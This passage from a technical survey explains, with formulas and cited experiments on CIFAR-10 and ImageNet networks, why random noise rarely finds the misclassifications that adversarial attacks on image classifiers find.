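- for splitting, the number of perturbations, the fraction kept, the number of random steps, the stopping threshold and the variation between repeated runs.

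## Why random noise rarely finds what an attacker finds

A linear classifier labels an image using a weighted sum of its pixel values. For such a classifier, a short calculation shows how much larger random noise must be than an adversarial perturbation to change the label. Most of the theory for deep networks extends that calculation.

### The linear case

Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of

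$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b,$$

and the correct label for picture $x$ is the positive one. The margin $m = f(x)$ is the amount by which the sum exceeds zero. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the label if $\sum_i w_i\delta_i \le -m$.

An attacker who may change every value by up to $a$ lowers the values with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Every term then pushes in the same direction, and the sum falls by $a\sum_i|w_i|$. The attack succeeds once this reaches $m$. Similar reasoning gives the adversarial distance in the other norms, as Franceschi and colleagues show:

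$$r_\infty = \frac{m}{\|w\|_1}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad r_1 = \frac{m}{\|w\|_\infty}.$$

The smallest L2 attack changes each value in proportion to its weight, while the smallest L1 attack changes only the value with the largest weight.

Random noise has no information about the signs of the weights, so its terms mostly cancel. Suppose the $\delta_i$ are independent and sub-Gaussian with variance proxy $\sigma^2$. As in the PROVEN bound, the proxies of the weighted terms add up. The sum therefore has proxy $\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$, and the usual tail bound gives

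$$\Pr[\text{label changes}] \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{r_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

For Gaussian noise the exact probability is $\Phi(-r_2/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is again the Gaussian distribution function.

The size of the noise depends on the dimension $d$, even though $d$ does not appear in this formula. A draw of $d$ values with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a typical L2 norm of $\sigma\sqrt d$, but only a part of size about $\sigma$ points towards the boundary. The rest moves the picture parallel to it. For noise to change the label in 1% of draws, $\sigma$ has to be $r_2/2.33$, so the norm of the noise is about $0.43\sqrt d$ times that of the smallest attack. This ratio is about 24 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 167 for a 224 by 224 picture.

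### The square-root rule

The earliest theorem of this kind is by Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They draw noise in a random direction with a fixed L2 norm, and find the largest norm at which at most a fraction $\tau$ of the draws change the label. For a linear classifier and any $\tau$ below 1/12, the average of this norm over all pictures, divided by the average adversarial distance, lies between

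$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/\tau)}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{1-12\tau}}.$$

At $\tau = 1\%$ these limits are $0.31\sqrt d$ and $1.07\sqrt d$, and the $0.43\sqrt d$ from the Gaussian formula lies between them. Their experiment with a linear support vector machine, an older type of classifier, agrees closely with that formula. The classifier separated handwritten fours from fives, with $d = 784$, for which the formula gives a ratio of $0.43\sqrt{784} \approx 12$. The measured ratio was also 12, with an average adversarial distance of 0.08 and a noise norm of 0.97 at $\tau = 1\%$. All the pictures had norm 1, so the noise was about as large as the picture. Two nonlinear versions had ratios of 11 and 10.

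In their 2016 paper, Fawzi and colleagues measure how far one has to go in a random direction to reach the boundary. They also study a mixture of noise and attack, in which an attacker searches for the smallest perturbation within a random subspace of $q$ dimensions. Such a subspace captures about $q/d$ of the squared length of $w$, so the smallest attack inside it has an L2 norm of about

$$\sqrt{\frac dq}\; r_2.$$

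This is the ordinary attack when $q = d$ and a single random direction when $q = 1$. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions, or about 31 on CIFAR-10, needs a perturbation only ten times as large as the smallest one possible without the restriction, so even a little freedom to choose the direction greatly reduces the perturbation needed. When $q$ is at least 250, the theorem puts the norm within about 14% of this estimate, at the confidence setting the paper uses as an example. The range is much wider for a single direction, because a random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away.

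Franceschi and colleagues extended the rule to other noise in 2018. For noise drawn uniformly from an $L_p$ ball, the ratio of the noise size to the adversarial distance in the same norm is of the order of

$$d^{1/p}\,\frac{\|w\|_{p'}}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1{p'} = 1.$$

For the L2 norm, the ratio is $\sqrt d$ for any weights. For the L-infinity norm, it depends on how evenly the weights are spread. It is $\sqrt d$ if they all have the same absolute size and about $0.8\sqrt d$ if $w$ points in a random direction. If only one weight differs from zero, the ratio is 1, because the output depends on a single input value and noise in other values can't cancel its effect. Noise then hardly needs to be larger than an attack. For the L1 norm with random weights, the ratio is about $\sqrt{2d\ln d}$, or 222 on CIFAR-10, because the attacker can change only the most sensitive value while the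 noise is spread over all of them.

Correlation between pixels is the other exception. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, scaled so that the variances add up to 1, the ratio is of the order of

$$\frac{\|w\|_2}{\|\sqrt\Sigma\,w\|_2}.$$

Independent noise of equal strength gives a ratio of $\sqrt d$ again. If nearly all the variance lies along $w$, the ratio falls to about 1. This is why the toy classifier that tells light pictures from dark ones failed so often when all pixels shared one random draw. The shared draw changes the picture's overall brightness, which is also what an attacker would change.

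### How flat the boundary has to be

The decision boundary of a deep network is curved, so the results for linear classifiers apply only if the boundary stays close to flat as far as the noise reaches. Franceschi and colleagues call this condition "locally approximately flat". They define it using two planes parallel to the one that touches the boundary at the point nearest the picture. These planes lie at distances $(1-\gamma)r$ and $(1+\gamma)r$ from the picture, where $r$ is the adversarial distance. Within a radius $\eta$ of the picture, every point on the near side of the first plane must have the same label as the picture, and every point beyond the second must have a different one. The bounds for linear classifiers then hold with additional factors of $1-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$.

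The radius is the demanding part, because the boundary has to look flat over a distance at least as large as the noise that changes the label. That noise is of the order of $\sqrt d$ times the adversarial distance, which means dozens or hundreds of times as large. Franceschi and colleagues add that the flatness only has to hold with high probability, not at every point.

The 2016 theorem expresses the same requirement as a limit on the curvature $\kappa$. This is one divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at its most sharply bent point. The condition is that $\kappa r_2$ is at most a constant times $q/d$. The reason is simple geometry. At a sideways distance $t$, a surface with curvature $\kappa$ departs from its tangent plane by about $\kappa t^2/2$. A perturbation in a random subspace moves sideways by about $t = r_2\sqrt{d/q}$ before it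 reaches the boundary, so the departure is

$$\frac{\kappa t^2}{2} = \frac{\kappa r_2^2}{2}\cdot\frac dq.$$

This is small compared with $r_2$ only if $\kappa r_2$ is small compared with $q/d$.

For a single random direction, the published constants make the condition almost impossible to meet. With ten classes, d = 3,072 and a guarantee that holds with a probability of only 50%, the radius of curvature would have to be nearly 400 million times the adversarial distance. But a limit on the sharpest bend is much stricter than random noise requires. Independent noise spreads its movement evenly over all directions, so what matters is mainly the average curvature. If $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_{d-1}$ are the curvatures along perpendicular directions of the boundary, Gaussian noise sees it displaced on average by about

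$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \kappa_i.$$

A boundary that bends sharply in a few directions and is flat in thousands of others can therefore still obey the square-root rule.

Trained networks seem to have boundaries of this kind. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the curvature of two small networks' boundaries at the points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Most of the curvatures were close to zero. Pictures largely shared the few strongly curved directions, so the researchers could collect 200 of them from one set of pictures and test them on another. Random noise had 25% of its norm in these 200 directions, as expected by chance, while adversarial perturbations had 60% to 64%. Noise confined to the curved directions also caused many more errors than equally strong noise perpendicular to them. In a test with independent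 pixel noise, most of the noise's strength is therefore in directions to which the network is nearly insensitive.

Two-dimensional slices of the boundary can mislead for the same reason. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows slices around one image. The boundary looks sharply curved, flat or very far away depending on the directions chosen, and it looks far away in the slice along two random directions.

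Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for many attacks on the same picture, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On CIFAR-10 they found 50 per picture, and the distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one to the next. Nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong class, would allow only about nine such attacks, because after an attack straight towards a flat boundary, no perpendicular direction reaches that boundary. The real boundary must therefore bend in the directions that the attacks use. Paiton and colleagues measured stronger curvature in those directions than in random subspaces, and found that training on attacks flattened the boundary. Even so, 50 directions out of 3,072 receive, on average, less than 2% of the squared norm of independent noise.

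The square-root rule has agreed well with tests on trained networks. In the 2016 tests, the average norm of the smallest attack was within 10% of the prediction for four networks, although these tests covered only subspaces with at least 1% of the dimensions.

### When the shape of the noise hardly matters

The tail bound applies to sub-Gaussian noise, but the actual failure rate depends even less on the distribution. The weighted sum $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$ has $d$ independent terms. If every value has mean zero and variance $s^2$, the variance of the sum is $s^2\|w\|_2^2$. If no weight dominates, meaning that the largest $|w_i|$ is small compared with $\|w\|_2$, the central limit theorem makes the sum nearly Gaussian, and

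$$P_{\text{fail}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r_2}{s}\right).$$

This formula depends on the noise only through its variance. Uniform noise between $-c$ and $c$ therefore has nearly the same effect as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $c/\sqrt3$. Laplace noise with scale $c$ corresponds to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,c$, and Student-t noise with scale $c$ and three degrees of freedom corresponds to $\sqrt3\,c$, even though its tails are heavy.

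The Gaussian approximation fails if one weight dominates, because the result then depends mainly on the noise in that one value, including the full effect of its tails. It can also be very wrong for extremely rare failures. Suppose all 3,072 weights have the same absolute size, the L-infinity adversarial distance is 8/255, and the noise is Student-t with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 8/255. The margin is then 32 standard deviations of the weighted sum, and the Gaussian formula gives a failure rate of about $10^{-224}$. The true rate is about one in ten million, because a single huge value can cross the margin alone. Clipping prevents this, since that value would have to change by 96 times the full range from black to white.

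### Gaussian and Cauchy noise on one classifier

For alpha-stable noise, the earlier rule for adding values gives the exact distribution of the weighted sum, even when the variance is infinite. Each term $w_i\delta_i$ has scale $c|w_i|$, so the sum is alpha-stable with scale

$$c\,\Big(\sum_i |w_i|^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

If every weight has absolute size 1, this is $c\,d^{1/\alpha}$. An attack that changes every value by $c$ moves the sum by $c\,d$. The advantage of the attack over noise of the same scale is therefore

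$$\frac{c\,d}{c\,d^{1/\alpha}} = d^{\,1-1/\alpha}.$$

This ratio is $\sqrt d$ for Gaussian noise and 1 for Cauchy noise, whose values do not cancel out at all. When $\alpha < 1$, the ratio is less than 1, so the noise typically changes the sum more than the attack does.

The next figures were calculated for this report as an illustration and are not published measurements. The classifier has d = 3,072 weights of equal absolute size. The L-infinity adversarial distance and the noise scale are both 8/255, and there is no clipping. For Gaussian noise, the scale is the standard deviation.

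| Noise | Margin divided by the scale of the weighted sum | Chance that the label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 55.4 | about $10^{-669}$ |
| Cauchy, one strength per image | 55.4 | 0.57% |
| Alpha-stable with α = 1.5, independent values | 14.5 | 0.37% |
| Cauchy, independent values | 1 | 25% |

The Gaussian figure is $\Phi(-\sqrt{3072})$. (With SciPy's convention for the scale, which doubles the variance, it would be about $10^{-336}$.) When the whole image shares one strength $S = c/|G|$, with $G$ a standard Gaussian draw, the weighted sum is $S\sqrt d\,Z$ for another standard Gaussian $Z$. This equals $c\sqrt d\,Z/|G|$, which is Cauchy with scale $c\sqrt d$, so the failure rate is

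$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.0057.$$

For independent Cauchy values the sum has scale $c\,d$, which is exactly the margin, and the rate is $\frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan 1 = \frac14$.

The Gaussian noise has a typical L2 norm of 1.74, the same as the smallest L2 attack on this classifier, but it practically never points in a direction that causes a misclassification.

The 25% for Cauchy noise comes from draws that far exceed the attacker's budget. Their median L2 norm is about 114, or 66 times the norm of the attack, so the 25% does not mean that heavy tails are good at finding attacks. The ratio of 66 is in line with the square-root rule, since $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55.

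Holding the size of each draw fixed shows that the tails give no special advantage here. Symmetric noise gives each value a random sign, whatever its size. If a draw has L2 norm $R$ and all the weights have the same absolute size, applying Hoeffding's lemma to the signs alone gives

$$\Pr[\text{label changes} \mid \|\delta\|_2 = R] \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,r_2^2}{2R^2}\right).$$

For a draw with the same norm as the attack, this is $e^{-1536}$, or about $10^{-667}$, for both Gaussian and Cauchy noise. On this classifier, heavy-tailed noise changes the label only because some of its draws are enormous.

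### The effect of clipping

Clipping removes the enormous changes. Let $\Delta_i = \mathrm{clip}(x_i+\delta_i) - x_i$ be the change that reaches the classifier, and $\mu_i$ its mean. Each $\Delta_i$ lies in an interval of width 1, so if the noise is independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_i w_i\Delta_i \le -m\Big] \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,\big(m+\sum_i w_i\mu_i\big)^2}{\|w\|_2^2}\right),$$

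provided that $m + \sum_i w_i\mu_i$ is positive. Apart from the means $\mu_i$, nothing in this bound depends on the noise distribution.

Suppose the picture in the example is mid-grey throughout. All the $\mu_i$ are then zero, and the bound on the failure rate is 0.24% for independent symmetric noise of any kind and any scale. For Cauchy noise with a scale of 8/255, the RMS change after clipping is 0.138, so the margin is 12.6 standard deviations of the weighted sum and the failure rate is about $10^{-35}$. Without clipping, it was 25%. Gaussian noise with the same scale still has a lower rate, about $10^{-669}$, because its RMS change is less than a quarter as large.

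The means matter more than this example suggests because their effects add up across pixels, as an attack's do. Suppose half the values are black and half are white, and the classifier gives positive weights to the white values and negative weights to the black ones. Suppose also that an attacker has to darken the white values and lighten the black ones by 8/255, or 0.031, to change the label. Clipped Cauchy noise with a scale of 8/255 raises black values and lowers white ones by 0.045 on average, so practically every draw changes the label. Clipped Gaussian noise of the same scale shifts them by only 0.013 on average and practically never changes the label.

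The same clipped Cauchy noise can therefore cause an error once in $10^{35}$ draws or on nearly every draw, depending on whether the loss of contrast aligns with the classifier's weights. Few real classifiers will have weights that match a picture so exactly. But clipped heavy-tailed noise affects a linear classifier without dominant weights mainly through its total power and this shift in the mean, and both are easy to measure.

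### Looking for a nearby boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider a tester who uses random noise to find out whether a boundary is close. The boundary is flat and lies at L2 distance $r$ from the picture. The tester draws points uniformly from the ball of radius $R \ge r$ around the picture. Their Theorem 1 bounds the chance that a draw lands on the other side:

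$$\Pr[\text{label changes}] \;\le\; \frac12\left(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

A short geometric argument gives this bound. The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius $\sqrt{R^2-r^2}$ centred on the boundary point nearest to the picture. A ball's volume is proportional to the $d$-th power of its radius, so the smaller ball has $(1-r^2/R^2)^{d/2}$ times the volume of the larger one.

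| Radius of the noise ball | Largest possible chance, d = 3,072 | Largest possible chance, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the adversarial distance | $3\times10^{-28}$ | about $10^{-1335}$ |
| 10 times | $1\times10^{-7}$ | about $10^{-329}$ |
| 50 times | 27% | $4\times10^{-14}$ |

Sutton and colleagues conclude that detecting the boundary takes a number of draws that grows exponentially with the dimension. This is true if the total norm of the noise stays fixed. If the noise on each value stays fixed instead, the radius grows as $R = \sigma\sqrt d$, and for large $d$ the bound approaches

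$$\frac12\,e^{-r^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

which no longer depends on the dimension. They mention this problem for perturbations with a fixed L-infinity norm. They also construct a case in which typical pictures lie closer and closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, and there the chance of detection does not vanish.

Real networks fail more often than the theorem allows. In experiments on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, Sutton and colleagues made 2,000 random draws for each picture from a ball whose radius was ten times the size of the smallest attack they had found on it. At least one draw changed the label for 41% of the vulnerable test pictures. If the boundary were flat and as far away as the smallest attack suggested, that figure would be at most 0.02%. Either the boundary bends towards the picture further out, or the attacks were not the smallest possible. Attacks twice as large as necessary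 would explain the difference, because the ball's radius would then be 20 times the true distance to the boundary, and at least one of 2,000 draws would almost always change the label.

These theorems compare noise with attacks but do not explain why the smallest attack is so small. A 2015 analysis by Fawzi and colleagues partly explains this for linear classifiers. If the two classes are equally common and $b = 0$, the average adversarial distance is at most half the distance between the classes' average pictures, plus a term that grows with the error rate. Photographs of cats and of lorries vary so much that their averages look alike, so a linear classifier that separated them accurately would be easy to attack.

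The cause is less clear for deep networks. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared attacks on images at several resolutions. In one comparison, the mean squared change fell from $6.7\times10^{-4}$ at a resolution of 64 to $4.3\times10^{-5}$ at 400, so the RMS change per value fell to about a quarter. If these resolutions are the side lengths of square images, the number of values grew 39-fold, and the L2 norm of the attack rose by only about 60%. The paper leaves open whether this pattern comes from the geometry of high-dimensional space, the structure of real images or the networks themselves.

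If the boundary is flat and clipping is negligible, a tester can turn a failure rate under Gaussian noise into an estimate of the adversarial distance by solving $P_{\text{fail}} = \Phi(-r_2/\sigma)$ for the distance:

$$r_2 = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-P_{\text{fail}}).$$

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is tested on one picture with a million draws of Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and never fails. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below 3 in a million with 95% confidence, so the adversarial distance is at least 4.5 standard deviations, or 0.45. The typical draw has an L2 norm of 5.5. The test therefore doesn't rule out an attack of norm about 0.45, which could change every value in the picture by only two brightness steps out of 255.

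## Noise and attacks measured on the same classifiers

The square-root rule assumes a nearly flat boundary, so researchers have had to check it on trained networks. Franceschi and colleagues began with a linear classifier that separates the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. For noise drawn uniformly from an $L_p$ ball, they searched for the radius at which 1.5% of draws change the label, and compared it with the estimate

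$$\zeta_0\sqrt d\,\left(\frac{\Gamma\big(\frac{2p-1}{2(p-1)}\big)}{\sqrt\pi}\right)^{1-1/p} r_p(x),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The constant $\zeta_0$ is the only part that does not come from the theory. They found that 0.72 fitted the digits, and kept this value for VGG-19, a deep network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. On 200 photographs, the estimate stayed close to the measured radius for every norm they tried. For the L2 norm it equals $0.51\sqrt d$ times the adversarial distance, while the formula for Gaussian noise gives $0.46\sqrt d$ at the same failure rate. On a 224 by 224 picture, the noise is then about 200 times as large as the smallest attack.

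They also used the estimate to predict how coarsely one can round a picture before VGG-19 changes its answer. Rounding to steps of size $\Delta$ causes errors of up to $\Delta/2$, so the largest tolerable step should be

$$\Delta = \frac{2\zeta_0}{\sqrt\pi}\,\sqrt d\; r_\infty(x),$$

or about 315 times the L-infinity adversarial distance. The prediction was a good approximation on 8,000 photographs, most of which kept their label with only about 3 bits, or eight brightness levels, per colour. By the formula, a picture that needs eight levels has an adversarial distance of about a tenth of one 8-bit brightness step. It survives drastic rounding, yet an attack too fine for an ordinary image file to store would change its label. The rounding included dithering, which scatters the errors and makes them more like independent noise than plain rounding would.

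Another test added Gaussian noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 photographs. At a failure rate of 15%, the theory predicts that the noise will be between $\frac12\sqrt d$ and $2\sqrt d$ times as large as the attack. Most results fell in this range, but those for photographs with large white areas were often above it. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that this is because white areas are often background, so the boundary's direction is not random with respect to them.

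### Two thousand draws per picture

Sutton and colleagues ran their test of 2,000 random draws per picture on CIFAR-10, the Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, the GTSRB traffic signs, and ImageNet. They trained a small network for each pair of classes in the first three datasets, and used two existing networks and 20,480 photographs for ImageNet. They attacked each picture by moving it in a straight line along the gradient of the loss, and recorded the smallest of 256 L2 norms between 0 and 5 that changed the label. They tested noise only on the pictures where the attack worked, and set the radius of the noise ball to a fixed multiple of that norm.

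The last three columns of the table give the share of attackable test pictures on which at least one of the 2,000 draws caused an error. The figures for pairs of classes are medians over several pairs.

| Test pictures | Accuracy | Attackable | Noise up to 2 times the attack | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pairs | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
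| GTSRB, pairs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10, pairs | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

The 41% for CIFAR-10 overstates the danger of the noise, because a picture counts if even one of 2,000 draws causes an error. The other 59% of the attackable pictures survived every draw, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.15% on each one's failure rate. The noise was strong, since a typical attack had an L2 norm of about 1, and noise ten times as large has an RMS change of 0.18 before clipping, nearly twice the harshest Gaussian level in CIFAR-10-C.

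The much lower figures for ImageNet agree with the square-root rule, since a factor of ten is about a third of $\sqrt d$ for Fashion-MNIST, a fifth for CIFAR-10 and a fortieth for ImageNet. But the 2.5% for ImageNet is still far more than a flat boundary would produce. As on CIFAR-10, attacks larger than necessary could explain part of the excess, because this attack tries only one direction, at sizes about 0.02 apart. Noise ten times the size of the attack may then be a hundred times the true distance to the boundary.

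### Tilting noise towards an attack

*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) extended the random search to 700,000 draws per picture, using ResNet-50s for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A picture counted as misclassified if any draw changed its label. Random search still found errors on far fewer pictures than the attacks did, except at large budgets. If none of the 700,000 draws changes a picture's label, its failure rate is below about 4 in a million, with 95% confidence.

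Rossolini then asked how much help noise needs to find what an attack found. Let $v$ be the attack's direction, scaled to an L2 norm of 1, and let $r$ be the attack's size in the chosen norm. The tester draws a vector $z$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussian values, adds a push of strength $\kappa$ (kappa) along $v$, and rescales the result to the size of the attack:

$$\eta = r\,\frac{\kappa v + z}{\|\kappa v + z\|_p}, \qquad R(\kappa) = \Pr\big[\,g(x+\eta) \ne y\,\big].$$

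The noise has no preferred direction at $\kappa = 0$ and approaches the attack as $\kappa$ grows. Rossolini calls $R$ the directional noisy risk and uses $\kappa = d^{1/4}$ as a reference, which is about 19.7 for ImageNet.

The next table gives results for a budget of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, from 2,000 ImageNet pictures with 256 draws each. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of the full budget in the direction of the gradient's signs. MI-FGSM takes several steps with momentum. DN is Rossolini's attack, which averages the gradient over ten noisy copies of the picture at each step. ViT-B is a medium-sized vision transformer.

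| Attack | Success, ResNet-50 | Errors at κ = 19.7 | κ for 25% errors | Success, ViT-B | Errors at κ = 19.7 | κ for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 | 100% | 1.9% | 202 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 11.8% | 37 | 99.8% | 6.5% | 59 |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 | 70.1% | 8.1% | 59 |
| DN | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 | 87.8% | 8.2% | 44 |

PGD changes the label of every picture, but noise tilted towards its direction rarely does. FGSM is a weaker attack, yet noise tilted towards its direction causes errors much more often. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32. PGD succeeded on every picture, but noise tilted towards its direction gave only 3.2% errors at the reference, against 10% for FGSM. Rossolini concludes that PGD finds narrow, isolated failures, while FGSM and DN point to broader regions that noise is more likely to reach. If so, an attack's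 success rate would be a poor guide to the risk from noise.

The conclusion about attack success seems right, but the one about narrow regions does not follow. With an L2 budget, noise at the reference tilt has only 5% of its length along the attack direction, so it lands far from the attacked picture. At such a small tilt, the result depends on how quickly the correct class's lead shrinks near the original picture. FGSM takes its direction from the gradient at the original picture, so it should do well. PGD can follow a curved path to a point deep inside another class, and the lead may shrink more slowly at the start of the straight line to that point. A low $R$ for PGD therefore doesn't measure the size of the failure region around the picture that PGD produced.

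A failure region can also be broad even though noise rarely lands in it. The region beyond a flat boundary is half of all space, but noise about as large as the smallest attack practically never reaches it.

Adding noise to the attacked picture is a more direct way to measure the width of a failure region. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) describes such a test on 125 attacked ImageNet pictures, using Gaussian noise of several strengths and random noise with the same distribution of pixel values as the attack. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) applies Gaussian noise to attacked pictures for CLIP models, including some with large vision transformers. Weak noise did little, but strong noise clearly raised the share of correct answers. CLIP models trained on attacks gained nothing from the added noise. Sutton and colleagues had expected from their theory that random noise would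 very rarely restore the correct answer for an attacked picture. With a flat boundary, however, strong noise brings an attacked picture back to the correct side in up to half of all draws, so only a recovery rate above one half would show that the boundary curves around the attack.

### Is the reference tilt still noise?

Rossolini defends the reference value by comparing the push with the total length of the noise. The random part has an L2 norm of about $\sqrt d = 388$, so a push of 19.7 hardly changes the noise's length or its angle to the attack. But as with a linear classifier, only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and the random part along $v$ has a standard deviation of 1. Untilted noise moves 19.7 standard deviations in a given direction about once in $10^{86}$ draws. For the CIFAR-10 reference value, about 7.4, the rate is 5 in $10^{14}$ draws.

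For a flat boundary at L2 distance $r_2$, with an attack that heads straight for it, the risk is approximately

$$R(\kappa) \approx \Phi\!\left(\kappa - \sqrt d\,\frac{r_2}{r}\right).$$

Suppose an ImageNet attack is 20 times larger than it needs to be. Untilted noise of the same size then causes an error about once in $10^{83}$ draws, while noise at the reference tilt causes an error in 62% of draws. The error rate at the reference tilt is therefore a poor estimate of the risk from untilted noise.

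Rossolini also reports that pictures failing often under untilted noise tend to fail often under slightly tilted noise. The rank correlation between the two failure rates was still relatively high at the reference value, but it compares only the order of the pictures. In the flat case above, that order stays the same at every $\kappa$, while the failure rates with and without the tilt can differ by more than 80 orders of magnitude. Rossolini does not claim that the reference value is optimal, and bases the conclusions on the behaviour at small $\kappa$ in general. A value of 2 or 3 would be easier to defend, since untilted noise moves three standard deviations in a given direction about once in 740 draws.

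Noise and attacks of equal L-infinity size are also only loosely matched. Rescaling sets the largest of the 150,528 noise values to 8/255, so the noise has a standard deviation of less than two brightness steps (of 1/255 each), while PGD can change every value by eight steps.

At $\kappa = 5$, most pictures with high failure rates were ones the network had classified with low confidence. Confidence is known to be unreliable under attack, but it may still help identify pictures at risk from ordinary noise.

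### Noise errors as a sign of nearby attacks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same geometry to argue in the opposite direction. If noise causes even a few errors, they say, a nearby attack is unsurprising. For a flat boundary, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is $r_2 = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the error rate under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. An error rate of 1% at a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a distance of about 0.23. On CIFAR-10, a typical noisy image is 24 times farther from the clean image than that.

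The experiment compared noise and attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained on noise and one trained on attacks. For each test image, it measured the noise level that gives 1% errors and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to what the formula for a flat boundary predicts. The network trained on attacks deviated most, with a boundary farther away than predicted.

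One of their examples shows that a prediction based on one wrong class can miss a much closer attack through another. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula puts the boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, and an attack aimed at the class found an error at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any wrong class reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If that boundary were flat, as the formula assumes, 38% of the noisy versions would be labelled "indri".

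Ford and colleagues also give an argument that needs no flat boundary. It rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which concerns how much space lies close to a given set. Let $E$ be the set of all points where the network is wrong, and $\mu$ the chance that a noisy picture lands in it. Whatever the shape of $E$,

$$\Pr\big[\text{the noisy picture lies within } t \text{ of } E\big] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac t\sigma\right).$$

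The two sides are equal if $E$ is everything beyond a flat boundary. For a given error rate, this shape leaves the most noisy pictures farther than $t$ from an error. The right side reaches one half at $t = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the same distance as in the flat case. So if 1% of noisy pictures are errors at a standard deviation of 0.1, at least half of all noisy pictures lie within 0.23 of an error.

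This theorem is about attacks on noisy pictures and does not limit how far the clean picture can be from an error. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier could be right everywhere within a distance of 5.71 of the clean picture and wrong everywhere beyond. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would still cause errors 1% of the time, and a typical noisy picture would be only about 0.16 from an error, but no attack on the clean picture with a norm below 5.71 would work. Measurements show that real networks are nothing like this, but the theorem alone does not rule it out.

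Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy versions of each test image and attacked each version with 200 steps of PGD. In all five networks, the median distance from a noisy image to an error was close to the theoretical maximum, so the networks could hardly become more robust around noisy images without making fewer errors in noise.

A noise test can also help expose a false defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, such as JPEG compression and random resizing, that other researchers had already shown to hide the gradient from the attacker without removing the weakness. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. However, a real defence can fail the same test. An MNIST network trained on adversarial examples resisted small L-infinity perturbations, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary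 network. The trained、network seems to resist attacks by thresholding pixel values, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

### The same geometry, different conclusions

The two readings describe different parts of one curve. One can trace such a curve by adding Gaussian noise of increasing strength to a CIFAR-10 picture with a flat boundary at an L2 distance of 0.23, as in the example above.

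| Typical noise norm, relative to the smallest attack | Standard deviation | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.0084 | about $10^{-169}$ |
| 10 times | 0.042 | 1.5 in 100 million |
| 24 times | 0.10 | 1% |

Sutton and colleagues tested noise up to ten times the size of the attack, found few errors, and concluded that random noise is an inefficient way to detect attacks. Ford and colleagues chose noise strong enough to cause a 1% error rate and concluded that such errors imply nearby attacks. Both conclusions can hold for the same classifier.

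Rossolini's figures allow a rough check of the shared assumption that the boundary is flat. The FGSM direction should be the same at every budget, so if the boundary is flat, doubling an L2 budget should halve the $\kappa$ that gives 25% errors. That $\kappa$ fell from 39 to 25 for ResNet-50, from 27 to 17 for VGG-16 and from 110 to 51 for ViT-B. After doubling, it was about a quarter higher than predicted for the first two networks and slightly lower than predicted for ViT-B.

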